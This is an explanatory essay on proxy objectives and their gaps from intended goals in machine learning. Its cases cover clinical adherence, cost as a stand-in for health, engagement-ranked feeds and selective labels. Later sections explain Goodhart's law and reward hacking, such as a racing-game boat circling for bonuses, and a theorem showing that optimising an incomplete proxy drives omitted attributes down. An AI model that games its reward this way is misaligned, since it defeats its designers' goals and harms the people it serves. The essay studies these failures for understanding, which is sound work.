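# Mismatched objectives and competing goals: why a deployed model needs inspection

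## Why an incompletely stated goal calls for inspection

A machine-learning model is a program that turns an input, such as a patient's record, into an output, such as a suggested treatment, and that gets its behaviour from data instead of hand-written rules. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the model over many examples to raise or lower one chosen quantity, called the objective, which is commonly prediction error. The objective rarely covers everything the designers want, so a model can score well on it and still fail at its intended purpose. This gap is one of the main reasons researchers give for examining a model beyond its score.

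Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, briefly illustrate the gap with a clinical system whose designers optimise it for cholesterol control and leave out adherence (whether patients keep taking the treatment). The example is realistic, because statins, the usual drugs for lowering cholesterol, work only while the patient takes them. Jurišić, Jurin and colleagues (2026), in *One-Year Gaps in Comprehensive Secondary Prevention After Acute Myocardial Infarction*, followed 2,976 heart-attack patients in the registry of a Zagreb hospital. Doctors prescribed statins to 98.0% of them at discharge, but within a year 34.9% had stopped or were taking the drug irregularly (both percentages exclude patients with missing records). Among those who kept taking it, 42.1% reached the target for LDL cholesterol, the form that doctors try to lower after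 a heart attack, compared with 4.7% of the others. The registry is observational, so the two groups may differ in other ways, and more than half of the patients who kept taking statins also missed the target. Still, a system that chose drugs without regard to adherence would ignore an important factor in cholesterol control.

Suppose the designers score each treatment by how far it lowers LDL in patients who take it as prescribed. Treatment A lowers LDL by 50%, but half the patients stop taking it. Treatment B lowers it by 40%, and 80% of patients stay on it. If patients who stop get no benefit, A lowers LDL by an average of 25% across everyone prescribed it, and B by 32%. A model that maximises the designers' score would still recommend A, because the score leaves out patients who stop.

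The intended goal is better health for everyone who receives a prescription. More generally, an intended goal is what the designers and the people affected want the model to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. The fall in LDL is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the designers use in place of that goal. If the model learns by trial and error, the objective takes the form of a reward, a number that the model receives after each attempt. The grader is the program, model or person that assigns this number. In the cholesterol system, the grader could be a few lines of code that convert a laboratory result into a score. Patients who quit in the third month would not affect the score unless someone had written the code to count them.

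### From a gap in the problem statement to a need for explanation

People want deployed systems to meet criteria besides accuracy, such as safety and nondiscrimination. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that these criteria often cannot be completely quantified. Nobody can list every test that a partly self-driving car would have to pass, or every hidden factor that might make a credit score discriminatory. When designers cannot write such a list, they often fall back on explanation, an account of why the model gives its outputs in terms a person can follow. Someone can then judge whether the reasoning is sound. Verification in the stricter sense, checking that a model meets an explicit requirement, is only possible once someone has stated that requirement.

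Doshi-Velez and Kim attribute the need for explanation to incompleteness in how people have formalised the problem. The designers left something out when they turned a wish into a mathematical task, which produces a bias that nobody has quantified. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish this from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position from several sensors may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is and reason formally with the result. A small data set or a poor sensor likewise produces variance of a known size.

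They give no formula, but the distinction fits on one line. Let U(x) be how well treatment x serves the intended goal, J(x) its true value on the objective, and Ĵ(x) the estimate of J(x) that the designers get from their data. Then:

U(x) − Ĵ(x) = [U(x) − J(x)] + [J(x) − Ĵ(x)]

The bracket on the right is uncertainty, which tends to shrink as more patients enter the data. A statistician can put error bars on it. The bracket on the left is incompleteness, which more records of the same kind do not reduce. For treatment A in the invented example, if U is the average fall in LDL across all patients, the left bracket is 25 minus 50, a shortfall of 25 percentage points that better measurement of J would never reveal. The formula also understates the problem because it assumes that U has a numerical value, and there may be no agreed number for fairness or good care.

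The boundary between the two categories can also move. Once someone thinks of adherence and starts to record it, its effect becomes another quantity estimated with error bars. What counts as incomplete depends on what the designers have thought to state, so the difficult part is noticing that a term is missing.

Neither training nor testing helps much in noticing that the objective is missing a term. Training searches for the model with the best value of J, and the usual test computes J again on patients whom the designers held back from training, so the test is missing the same term. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore describe incompleteness as a barrier to both optimisation and evaluation. A model that always recommends treatment A would get an excellent test score, because the test measures only J.

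An explanation can bring the reader's own knowledge into this loop. Suppose the cholesterol system lists the inputs that most affect its recommendations: LDL level, age, kidney function and other drugs. A doctor may notice that the list omits side effects, past refills and the number of pills a day, and may remember patients who stopped treatment. She can notice this without having written "check adherence" in a specification beforehand. Doshi-Velez and Kim take this idea from the psychologist Frank Keil and his colleagues, who observed that explanations can draw attention to an incompleteness.

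They conclude only that explanations are "one of ways" to make the effects of such gaps visible. Inspection is broader and includes any examination of a model beyond its score on the objective, whether by explanation, audit or targeted test. These methods differ in what the inspector has to know beforehand. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, point out that anyone who monitors a system by measurement must generally decide in advance what data to collect. A lender who records race, sex and age can find disparities along those lines but may miss a group that nobody thought to record. They argue that explanations covering all the factors behind a model's outputs can let people find flaws they were not looking for. If they are right, this is the best reason to want explanations in addition to more tests.

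### A misstated goal and an unknown exchange

Doshi-Velez and Kim list five scenarios in which a problem statement is incomplete: scientific understanding, safety, ethics, mismatched objectives and multi-objective trade-offs. Their examples of mismatched objectives are the cholesterol system and an automotive engineer who studies engine data to build a better car but whose model only predicts engine failures.

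In both cases the algorithm optimises a proxy for a larger purpose. The mismatch can also come from the data. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, describe a diagnostic model for a disease that doctors can confirm only by surgery. Patients treated without surgery never receive a confirmed diagnosis, so the model's predictions for this substantial group cannot be checked. Its measured accuracy covers only the patients who had surgery, but the hospital wants a diagnosis for everyone who comes in.

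A multi-objective trade-off is a different kind of gap. Doshi-Velez and Kim write that designers may fully specify every goal and still not know how much of one they must give up to gain some of another, as when privacy competes with prediction quality or with non-discrimination. They add that people may then have to decide case by case.

Repairing a mismatched objective can easily produce a trade-off. Suppose the designers of the cholesterol system learn of the omission and add adherence as a second number. (The number will be rough. Of the 713 patients in the Zagreb registry with a recorded reason for stopping or irregular use, 23.4% said they were in fact taking the drug.) Both goals are reasonable, but they conflict if stronger doses drive more patients to quit. A trial could measure how many patients leave treatment for each further cut in LDL, but it could not settle how much lost adherence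 is worth accepting for that cut, because that depends on what people value. At most, the data can identify the options that cannot be improved on one goal without losing on the other, which economists and engineers call the Pareto front. If the designers simply add the two numbers together, they have chosen how much of one goal to trade for the other, perhaps without discussing it.

So an inspection has to show different things for the two problems. For a mismatched objective, someone has to find what the objective omits. In a trade-off, the goals are already stated, and people need to see how much of one they must give up to get more of the other.

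A year before Doshi-Velez and Kim, Lipton (2016) made a closely related claim in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. He surveyed researchers' reasons for wanting interpretable models and found them diverse and sometimes conflicting. What they had in common was that the demand arises where the formal objectives of training, in practice the score on a test set, diverge from what matters in deployment. The usual metrics need only the model's predictions and the correct answers, so anyone who has both and still asks for an interpretation must care about something the metrics do not capture. His example is a hiring algorithm, which ought to serve productivity, ethics and legality together, although designers can usually optimise only productivity directly. In the version published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2018, he adds that if aims like ethics and legality were easy to write as functions,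 designers could simply put them into the objective and consider the problem solved.

A demand for explanations does not prove that a model's stated objective is incomplete. Lipton allows that a person may just feel more at ease with a model she understands, even if the understanding serves no obvious purpose. He also notes that, for some problems, designers could narrow the gap between the stated objective and the real goal with richer objectives and better metrics, which would reduce the need for explanations. He doubts that this works for fairness, where people struggle to say precisely what success would be. Inspection is probably most useful when people cannot yet state what is missing from the objective. Once they can, they should usually state it and measure it.

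### When no explanation is needed, and what the argument assumes

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that a model does not need explaining if either unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or people have studied the problem so well, and validated the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust its decisions even though it is imperfect. They cite ad servers, mail sorting by postal code, and aircraft collision avoidance as systems that run without explanation.

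The original passage joins its two exemptions with "or", but Marcinkevičs and Vogt summarise it with "and", writing that interpretability is unnecessary when the problem is well known *and* has no strong consequences. Under their version, collision avoidance would need an explanation because lives depend on it. Under the original, a record of validated use can exempt even a system with lives at stake, which invites the objection that enough validation can replace explanation altogether. The cholesterol system would not qualify for the low-stakes exemption. It might qualify for the other, but only if the validation tracked what happened to patients after they went home, since more tests on the same LDL score would again leave out adherence.

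All of this supports inspection in principle, but whether explanations reveal such gaps is an empirical question. Doshi-Velez and Kim called for experiments in which people do a real task with the help of an explanation and researchers count results such as errors found or discrimination reduced. For the cholesterol system, researchers could give one group of doctors the recommendations alone and another group the recommendations with explanations, then count how many in each group noticed that adherence was missing.

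Few researchers have tested explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a database of publications and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 used terms in the title or abstract that suggested human testing, and 128, or 0.7% of the total, included a human study. The keyword search will have missed studies described in other terms, but Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share only to 7%. In some of the human studies, researchers asked participants little more than whether they found the output explainable, which doesn't show whether it helped them find a flaw.

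Some explanations are also likely to fail at the task. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues observe in *Explaining Explanations* (2018) that the full list of a neural network's parameters and operations is a complete explanation of it. For a common image classifier, that means about 50 million parameters and ten billion operations per image, which nobody can read. Any account short enough to follow leaves things out, possibly including the flaw that an inspector needs to see. The risk is greatest with post hoc explanations, which people produce after training for a model they cannot read directly. Lipton warned that designers who tune these explanations to satisfy their audience may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading accounts.

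Kim and Doshi-Velez report such a case involving saliency maps, which are images that highlight the parts of a picture on which a model's prediction supposedly depends. Many methods for making these maps gave similar results for a trained network and for one that made random predictions. Researchers had overlooked this partly because the maps matched what they expected to see. The doctor could make the same mistake with her list of inputs. If it looks like the list she would have written, she may approve it without asking about adherence.

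More recent research has focused less on whether explanations look convincing and more on what would make them trustworthy as evidence. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), most current interpretability tasks try to infer structures that the available data do not uniquely determine, so several explanations may fit the same model equally well. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretation could evaluate models more fully than test scores do, provided that its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. To meet their standard, an explanation of the cholesterol system would have to make a prediction that could turn out false, such as that the recommendation stays the same when a patient's record shows three abandoned prescriptions.

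## Choosing a measurable stand-in for the goal

The mismatch between a model's objective and its intended goal often arises before training. The designers' records don't contain the quantity they want to predict, so they train the model to predict the closest one available. The recorded outcome that a model learns to predict is called its label, or target variable. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives an example from hiring. A company wants software that finds good employees among job applicants. Its personnel files don't record who is a good employee, so it might use "rarely late" as the label. Poorer people are late more often because of traffic jams or problems with public transport. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, the label puts them at a disadvantage even when they outperform their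 colleagues in other ways.

Suppose a model predicts Y perfectly. For each person, its error about X is then exactly Y − X. How much this matters depends on how the gap varies. If Y falls short of X by the same amount for everyone, ranking people by Y puts them in the same order as ranking them by X, and a programme that takes the top 3% takes the right people. If the gap varies at random, some people lose their place by bad luck. The worst case is a gap that differs between groups, because the same score then means different things for each. For people in groups A and B who share a score s:

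E[X | Y = s, A] − E[X | Y = s, B] = E[Y − X | Y = s, B] − E[Y − X | Y = s, A]

Here E[X | Y = s, A] is the average of X among members of group A with score s. At the same score, the two groups differ in what the designers care about by exactly as much as their gaps differ. In an invented example, a hospital wants to know how much care patients need but records only how much they receive. Patients in group A receive all the care they need, and patients in group B receive 70%. At a score of $10,000, a patient in A needs $10,000 of care and a patient in B needs about $14,300. If the hospital sets its cut-off at that score, it turns away a patient in B who needs $12,000 of care and accepts one in A who needs $10,500.

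When a model is trained on a proxy, giving it more information can make it worse at predicting the true outcome. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that designers should leave out an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it correlates with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. The paper uses the example of a criminal risk score that treats arrest as a proxy for criminal behaviour. If two people have the same criminal record but one lives where police patrol heavily, she may have committed fewer crimes, because a larger share of them led to arrest, yet she is more likely to be arrested again. Adding address as an input would therefore improve the prediction of arrests but could worsen the prediction of crime.

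### Health care costs in place of health

The best-documented case comes from American hospitals. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

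Places are expensive, so hospitals want to give them to the patients who would benefit most. Estimating that benefit for each patient is a hard causal problem. Health systems avoid it by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. The developers of this algorithm then used future spending to represent need, so the label was two steps removed from the benefit hospitals cared about.

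The algorithm predicted a patient's total medical spending in the next year from a year of insurance claims data, which included age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues worked with automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their primary-care doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

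The researchers obtained scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients from 2013 to 2015 and linked them to health records. They then compared the health of Black and White patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia than White patients with equal scores.

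The algorithm did, however, predict its own label, cost, well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and the costs were also close among the highest scores. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, so an accurate forecast of spending had to understate how ill they were. Black patients had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

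All the patients had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest possible reasons from earlier research. Poverty makes care harder to use, even with insurance, because of distance, transport, work and child care. Discrimination and mistrust may also matter. In one trial, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor. The hospital data don't show how much each factor contributed.

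To estimate the disparity's effect on Black patients, the researchers simulated its removal. They replaced healthier White patients just above the enrolment threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase, the study's best-known result, is not a forecast of what a better label would achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual conditions in the year in question, which no model could have known beforehand.

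A second experiment comes closer to that forecast. The researchers trained three new models that differed only in their label: total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of active chronic conditions. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
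|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but performance differed by at most 4.4 percentage points. The share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last. A team that compared only the middle columns might reasonably have called the models interchangeable. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) repeats the comparison with two simple regression models, identical except that one was trained on cost and the other on the number of conditions. The paired gap between them was 0.47 conditions (interval 0.35 to 0.58), in a group whose members averaged 1.35 conditions.

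Doctors corrected little of this. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If it had enrolled patients at random, at the same rates within each band of scores, 18.3% would have been Black, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If it had chosen the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band, the figure would have been 26.9%.

Cost was a plausible stand-in because the programme's goal was partly to save money. The Society of Actuaries also used cost prediction to measure accuracy when it evaluated ten widely used algorithms of this kind. After Obermeyer and colleagues told the manufacturer of their results, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the label with an index that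 combined predicted health and predicted cost, while leaving the rest of the model unchanged, cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Outside researchers rarely see an algorithm's inputs, its objective and what later happened to the people it scored. Obermeyer and colleagues saw all three. The outcomes revealed the disparity, but the algorithm would have looked fair if the researchers had compared its scores only with later spending. Because they knew the algorithm predicted spending, they could check its scores against spending and rule out poor prediction of the label as the cause. Access to the inputs let them confirm that the algorithm did not use race, and it let them train new models on the same kind of data with only the label changed. None of this required an explanation of individual predictions. A list of the most influential inputs would probably have featured past costs and diagnoses,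 which a doctor could easily have found reasonable.

They did not test the other substitution, which uses need as a stand-in for benefit. *Better Together?* (2025) offers some evidence on a similar assumption, from a field experiment in which an algorithm supported child protection workers who decide which families to investigate. The researchers measured the result with an index of harm to children. Harm fell most in the groups of children for whom the algorithm most improved how investigations were targeted, which suggests that intervention helped more when workers chose children in greater danger. The assumption would still need its own test in hospital care.

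### When several labels are defensible

For the care-management programme, a measure of illness is arguably closer to the goal than cost. In other settings no candidate is clearly best. An employer could predict a salesperson's annual sales or how well she works with others, and a lender has to decide how many months of missed payments count as a default. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) studies how much such choices affect who gets selected. Its title refers to the variation in selections that comes from choosing among reasonable labels, or among ways of combining them.

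Their main tool is what they call an index model. The designers train a separate model for each label, put the predictions on a common scale, and take a weighted average:

score(x) = α₁ŷ₁(x) + α₂ŷ₂(x) + … + α_K ŷ_K(x)

Each ŷ is the prediction for one label, and the weights α are zero or more and add up to one. Giving one label all the weight is the same as choosing that label alone. If the programme has κ places, a person's case is ambiguous when some sets of weights put her among the top κ and others don't. She is a "stable point" if every set of weights gives the same decision.

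Suppose there are two places and three patients. Ana is at the 95th percentile for both predicted cost and predicted illness. Ben is at the 90th for cost and the 60th for illness, and Carla is at the 70th for cost and the 85th for illness. If cost has weight w and illness has weight 1 − w, Ana scores 95 whatever the weights and always gets a place. Ben scores 60 + 30w and Carla scores 85 − 15w, so Ben gets the second place when w is above 5/9 and Carla gets it when w is below. Changing the weights can therefore move the place from one patient to the other without any change in their health.

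Watson-Daniels and colleagues tested this on a synthetic data set that Obermeyer's team had released to mimic the hospital records. With the label fixed, switching among models that predict it almost equally well could change the selection for slightly over 2% of cases when the label was total cost, and just over 1% when it was chronic conditions. Varying the weights on the three labels could change it for nearly 5%. The comparison is rough because the formulas they cite divide the first two figures by the number of people selected and the third by everyone in the sample. When they selected the top 10% of patients, more than half of those chosen were stable points, so a hospital can say that the selection of those patients did not depend on the choice of label.

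They also searched for the weights that would put the most Black patients in the top 3%. The best weights were 95% on chronic conditions, 5% on total costs and none on avoidable costs, and the resulting ranking still captured each outcome reasonably well. But searching this way assumes that every candidate label has some merit as a basis for allocation. If cost is a bad measure of need, mixing it in doesn't give the designers useful freedom. The method can show how much the ranking depends on the choice of label, but people still have to argue about which labels should be candidates.

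Public agencies already use such stand-ins. Watson-Daniels and colleagues describe a tool in Allegheny County that ranks homeless people for housing. It adds up the predicted chances that a person will, within a year, need inpatient mental health care, be booked into jail, or visit an emergency room at least four times. Adding the three gives them equal weight. A person in great need who avoids hospitals and the police would score low on all of them.

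### Engagement in place of what users value

Social media companies face the same problem on a larger scale. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) points out that a high-level goal such as keeping users entertained does not help a platform decide which post to show a particular person at a given moment. Platforms therefore rank posts by how likely the person is to engage with them, for example by replying, sharing or lingering. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts using predictions of ten such actions.

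Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether this proxy matched what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of them. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. One question was whether they wanted to see tweets like this one when they used Twitter. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of whom people choose to follow.

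Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much ratings varied among the most recent tweets. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is medium. They found that the tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and were more partisan (0.24). Among political tweets alone, the effect on expressed anger was 0.75. Readers felt worse about their political opponents after reading the tweets the algorithm chose (−0.17).

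Overall, people wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the most recent ones (0.06), but they wanted to see its political tweets less (−0.18). Engagement was therefore a passable proxy for what people wanted on average, but a poor one for political content. Cost had similarly seemed a passable proxy for health until someone compared Black and White patients.

An obvious fix is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly twenty they had rated. This timeline was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's. However, the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Stated preference is also a proxy, and ranking by it could show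 people more of what they already believe. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility without adding content from the reader's own side.

These results are limited by the small pool of twenty tweets, about half of which the algorithm had chosen. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study captured single moments, so it cannot show that the ranking changes anyone's views over time. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect on how people felt about their political opponents after up to three months.

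A newer audit suggests that the gap also differs between groups of users. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected feeds from 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring, and compared them with the values users reported holding. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The posts that the algorithm promoted from among these tended to run against users' values (−0.15), more so for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A replication also found a clear mismatch for Democrats but a slight match for Republicans.

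Replies may be part of the reason. People tended to like and repost what fitted their values, but Democrats in particular often replied to posts that did not. Epstein and colleagues note that X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people reply to argue, the algorithm would show them more of what they object to. The researchers say this explanation still needs a causal test, but their results suggest that "engagement" combines several labels, some much closer to what users value than others.

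### Labels that depend on earlier decisions

Even a label that records the right kind of outcome can mislead if an earlier decision determined who has one. Researchers call this problem selective labels, and the diagnostic model trained only on patients who had surgery is an example. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines a less obvious effect in models that predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, from an electrocardiogram (ECG). When a patient's ECG looks normal, a doctor is likely to order the definitive test only if something else, such as the patient's symptoms, is worrying. Among patients with normal ECGs, those who were tested are therefore sicker than those who weren't, and a model trained on the tested patients can learn to treat a normal ECG as a warning sign.

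In other data everyone has an outcome, but the earlier decision has changed it. For example, a child may have avoided harm because social workers intervened. The agency wants to know the risk if nobody intervenes, but its records mix children who received help with children who did not. A model trained on those records can rate children as low-risk because help works for them. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, describe a way to fix this by training only on cases where nobody intervened. This works if the records include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, and if every kind of case had some chance of going without help, but neither condition is guaranteed.

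Zhang and Coston tested whether large language models, which analysts increasingly use to write such prediction code, make this repair unprompted. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic tasks in child welfare, health care and employment. Without a hint, the six older models never made the repair in child welfare or health care, while the five newer models available in September 2026 made it in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of health-care responses and 78% of employment responses. A short description of how the decisions affected outcomes brought the newer models close to 100%, which shows that they could write the correct code but often did not identify from the task alone that it was needed.

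Analysts may not catch the omission. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that researchers had told their AI agent to favour. The explanations that accompany the code are not a reliable safeguard either. In 57% of the newer models' child-welfare responses without a hint, the text stated that past decisions had affected the outcomes, but the code did not adequately correct for this. Some responses stated that their predictions described risk under past practice rather than risk without help. An analyst could agree with that statement and still deploy a model that predicts the wrong thing.

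## How optimisation pulls the proxy away from the goal

The gap between medical costs and health existed in the insurance claims before anyone trained a model on them. Other proxies follow the goal closely in all the data the designers have, and diverge from it only when a system starts to optimise them. This is usually called Goodhart's law, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) quote in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." They credit the modern wording to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin, and some of the ideas behind it to a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. The law also applies to people. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, mention universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve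 their ratings.

In a small invented example, two goods, a and b, share a budget of 10. The intended goal is √a + √b, so each extra unit of either good is worth less than the one before. The proxy counts only √a, perhaps because nobody has found a way to measure b.

| Amounts (a, b) | Proxy: √a | Goal: √a + √b |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| (8, 2) | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| (9, 1) | 3.00 | 4.00 |
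| (10, 0) | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The system first spends its 6 remaining units on a and leaves b unchanged, so the goal rises by exactly as much as the proxy. An analyst with data from this stage alone would find a perfect correlation between the two. Once the budget runs out, the system can get more of a only by taking from b. At (8, 2), moving a small amount from b to a raises √a by about 0.18 per unit moved and lowers √b by about 0.35, but the proxy includes only the gain. The proxy is even lower at the best possible split, 5 of each with a goal value of 4.47, than at (8, 2).

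The final state is still better than the starting one, so someone who compared only those two would report an improvement, even though the goal's value had fallen by a quarter from 4.24.

A shared budget is only one reason why a proxy and a goal separate. Gao and colleagues use a list of four mechanisms by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The mildest is "regressional": the proxy equals the goal plus random noise, so choosing the highest score partly means choosing lucky noise. If the goal X and the noise Z are independent and normally distributed, an option with proxy score x̂ has an expected value of

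E[X | x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If X and Z both average zero and vary equally, an option that scores 10 is worth 5 on average. The designers get less than the score indicates, but a higher score still means a better option on average, so noise of this kind cannot make the goal fall.

An "extremal" failure occurs when optimisation reaches situations unlike those in the data, where the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it did. Suppose longer answers were always better in the examples from which a grader learned. A model that keeps lengthening its answers will eventually pass the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues compare this mechanism to a proxy that omits something relevant, as in the two-goods example. A "causal" failure involves a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding does not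 make an answer informative. In an "adversarial" failure, the system manipulates the proxy itself.

### What happens to whatever the proxy omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a general version of the two-goods problem. A person's utility rises with each of several attributes of the world. Like the budget, a constraint rules out having more of everything. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The proxy counts some of the attributes and omits at least one. The system changes the world step by step within the constraint and eventually maximises the proxy.

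Under these assumptions, if the process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final. This is why b ends at zero in the two-goods example.

That result does not imply that the final state is bad, and (10, 0) was better than (2, 2). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which it must be bad. For any level of utility u, however low, optimising the proxy will eventually bring utility down to u or below if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when, for each u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Loosely, this means that moving far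 enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are the typical cause. With some technical conditions, it is enough that each further unit of an attribute adds less and less utility relative to the resources it uses.

The square-root example cannot show this, because b cannot fall below zero. Suppose instead that b can go negative, as a bank balance can, and that the goal is −e^(−a) − e^(−b) and the proxy is −e^(−a). The proxy rises at each of the following steps, because a increases. The goal improves from −0.27 at (2, 2) to −0.14 at (8, 2), but then falls to −1.00 at (10, 0), which is worse than at the start. If the system can overdraw b by 5, it ends at (15, −5), where the goal is about −148.

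Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, but well-being is extremely hard to measure. If the proxy includes only two of these four attributes, optimising it eventually pushes overall utility below its starting level, whichever two the designers choose.

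They also prove that two remedies work in their model. The first is to hold every omitted attribute constant, which in the two-goods example would stop the system at (8, 2). This is difficult because the system has to protect things that nobody listed. The second is to change the proxy as the system runs. A person who looked at (8, 2) would see that b now matters twice as much as a, and could tell the system to raise √b instead. This gives steady improvement if she always chooses the attributes that currently matter most, the system moves slowly relative to how often she checks, and the system never destroys one resource without using it to gain another. Without that last condition, switching the system off immediately gives her the best worst-case guarantee.

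The theorem does not predict when, or whether, a real system will pass its peak. It assumes a fixed proxy and an optimiser that never stops, whereas developers end training runs, revise rewards and work with imperfect algorithms. Some omitted attributes can also only fall so far, which limits the damage. The theorem doesn't cover omitted attributes that improve with the proxy because they don't compete for the same resources. Its practical use is to identify the dangerous combination of strong optimisation, a shared constraint and an omitted attribute that can fall a long way.

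### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues asked when designers can be sure that raising the proxy will never lower the goal, whatever route training takes. Failures where the proxy rises but the goal falls are called reward hacking. The model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, without doing the intended task. In one well-known case, a boat in a racing game went in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track.

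Their definition compares policies. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its actions, and its value V under a reward function is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards usually counting for less. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

V₁(π) < V₁(π′) and V₂(π) > V₂(π′)

In words, the proxy prefers one policy and the goal prefers the other. If no such pair exists, the reward functions are unhackable.

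Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. Suppose first that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, although the owner would rather have the two rooms. A proxy can also safely assign 1 to every room if the attic is really worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, that proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone. Roughly, a designer can omit details as long as the omitted details together matter less than any single detail she includes.

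Even the safe proxies fail once the robot can act at random. For example, the earlier proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom ranks a worse policy above a better one. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A policy that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner.

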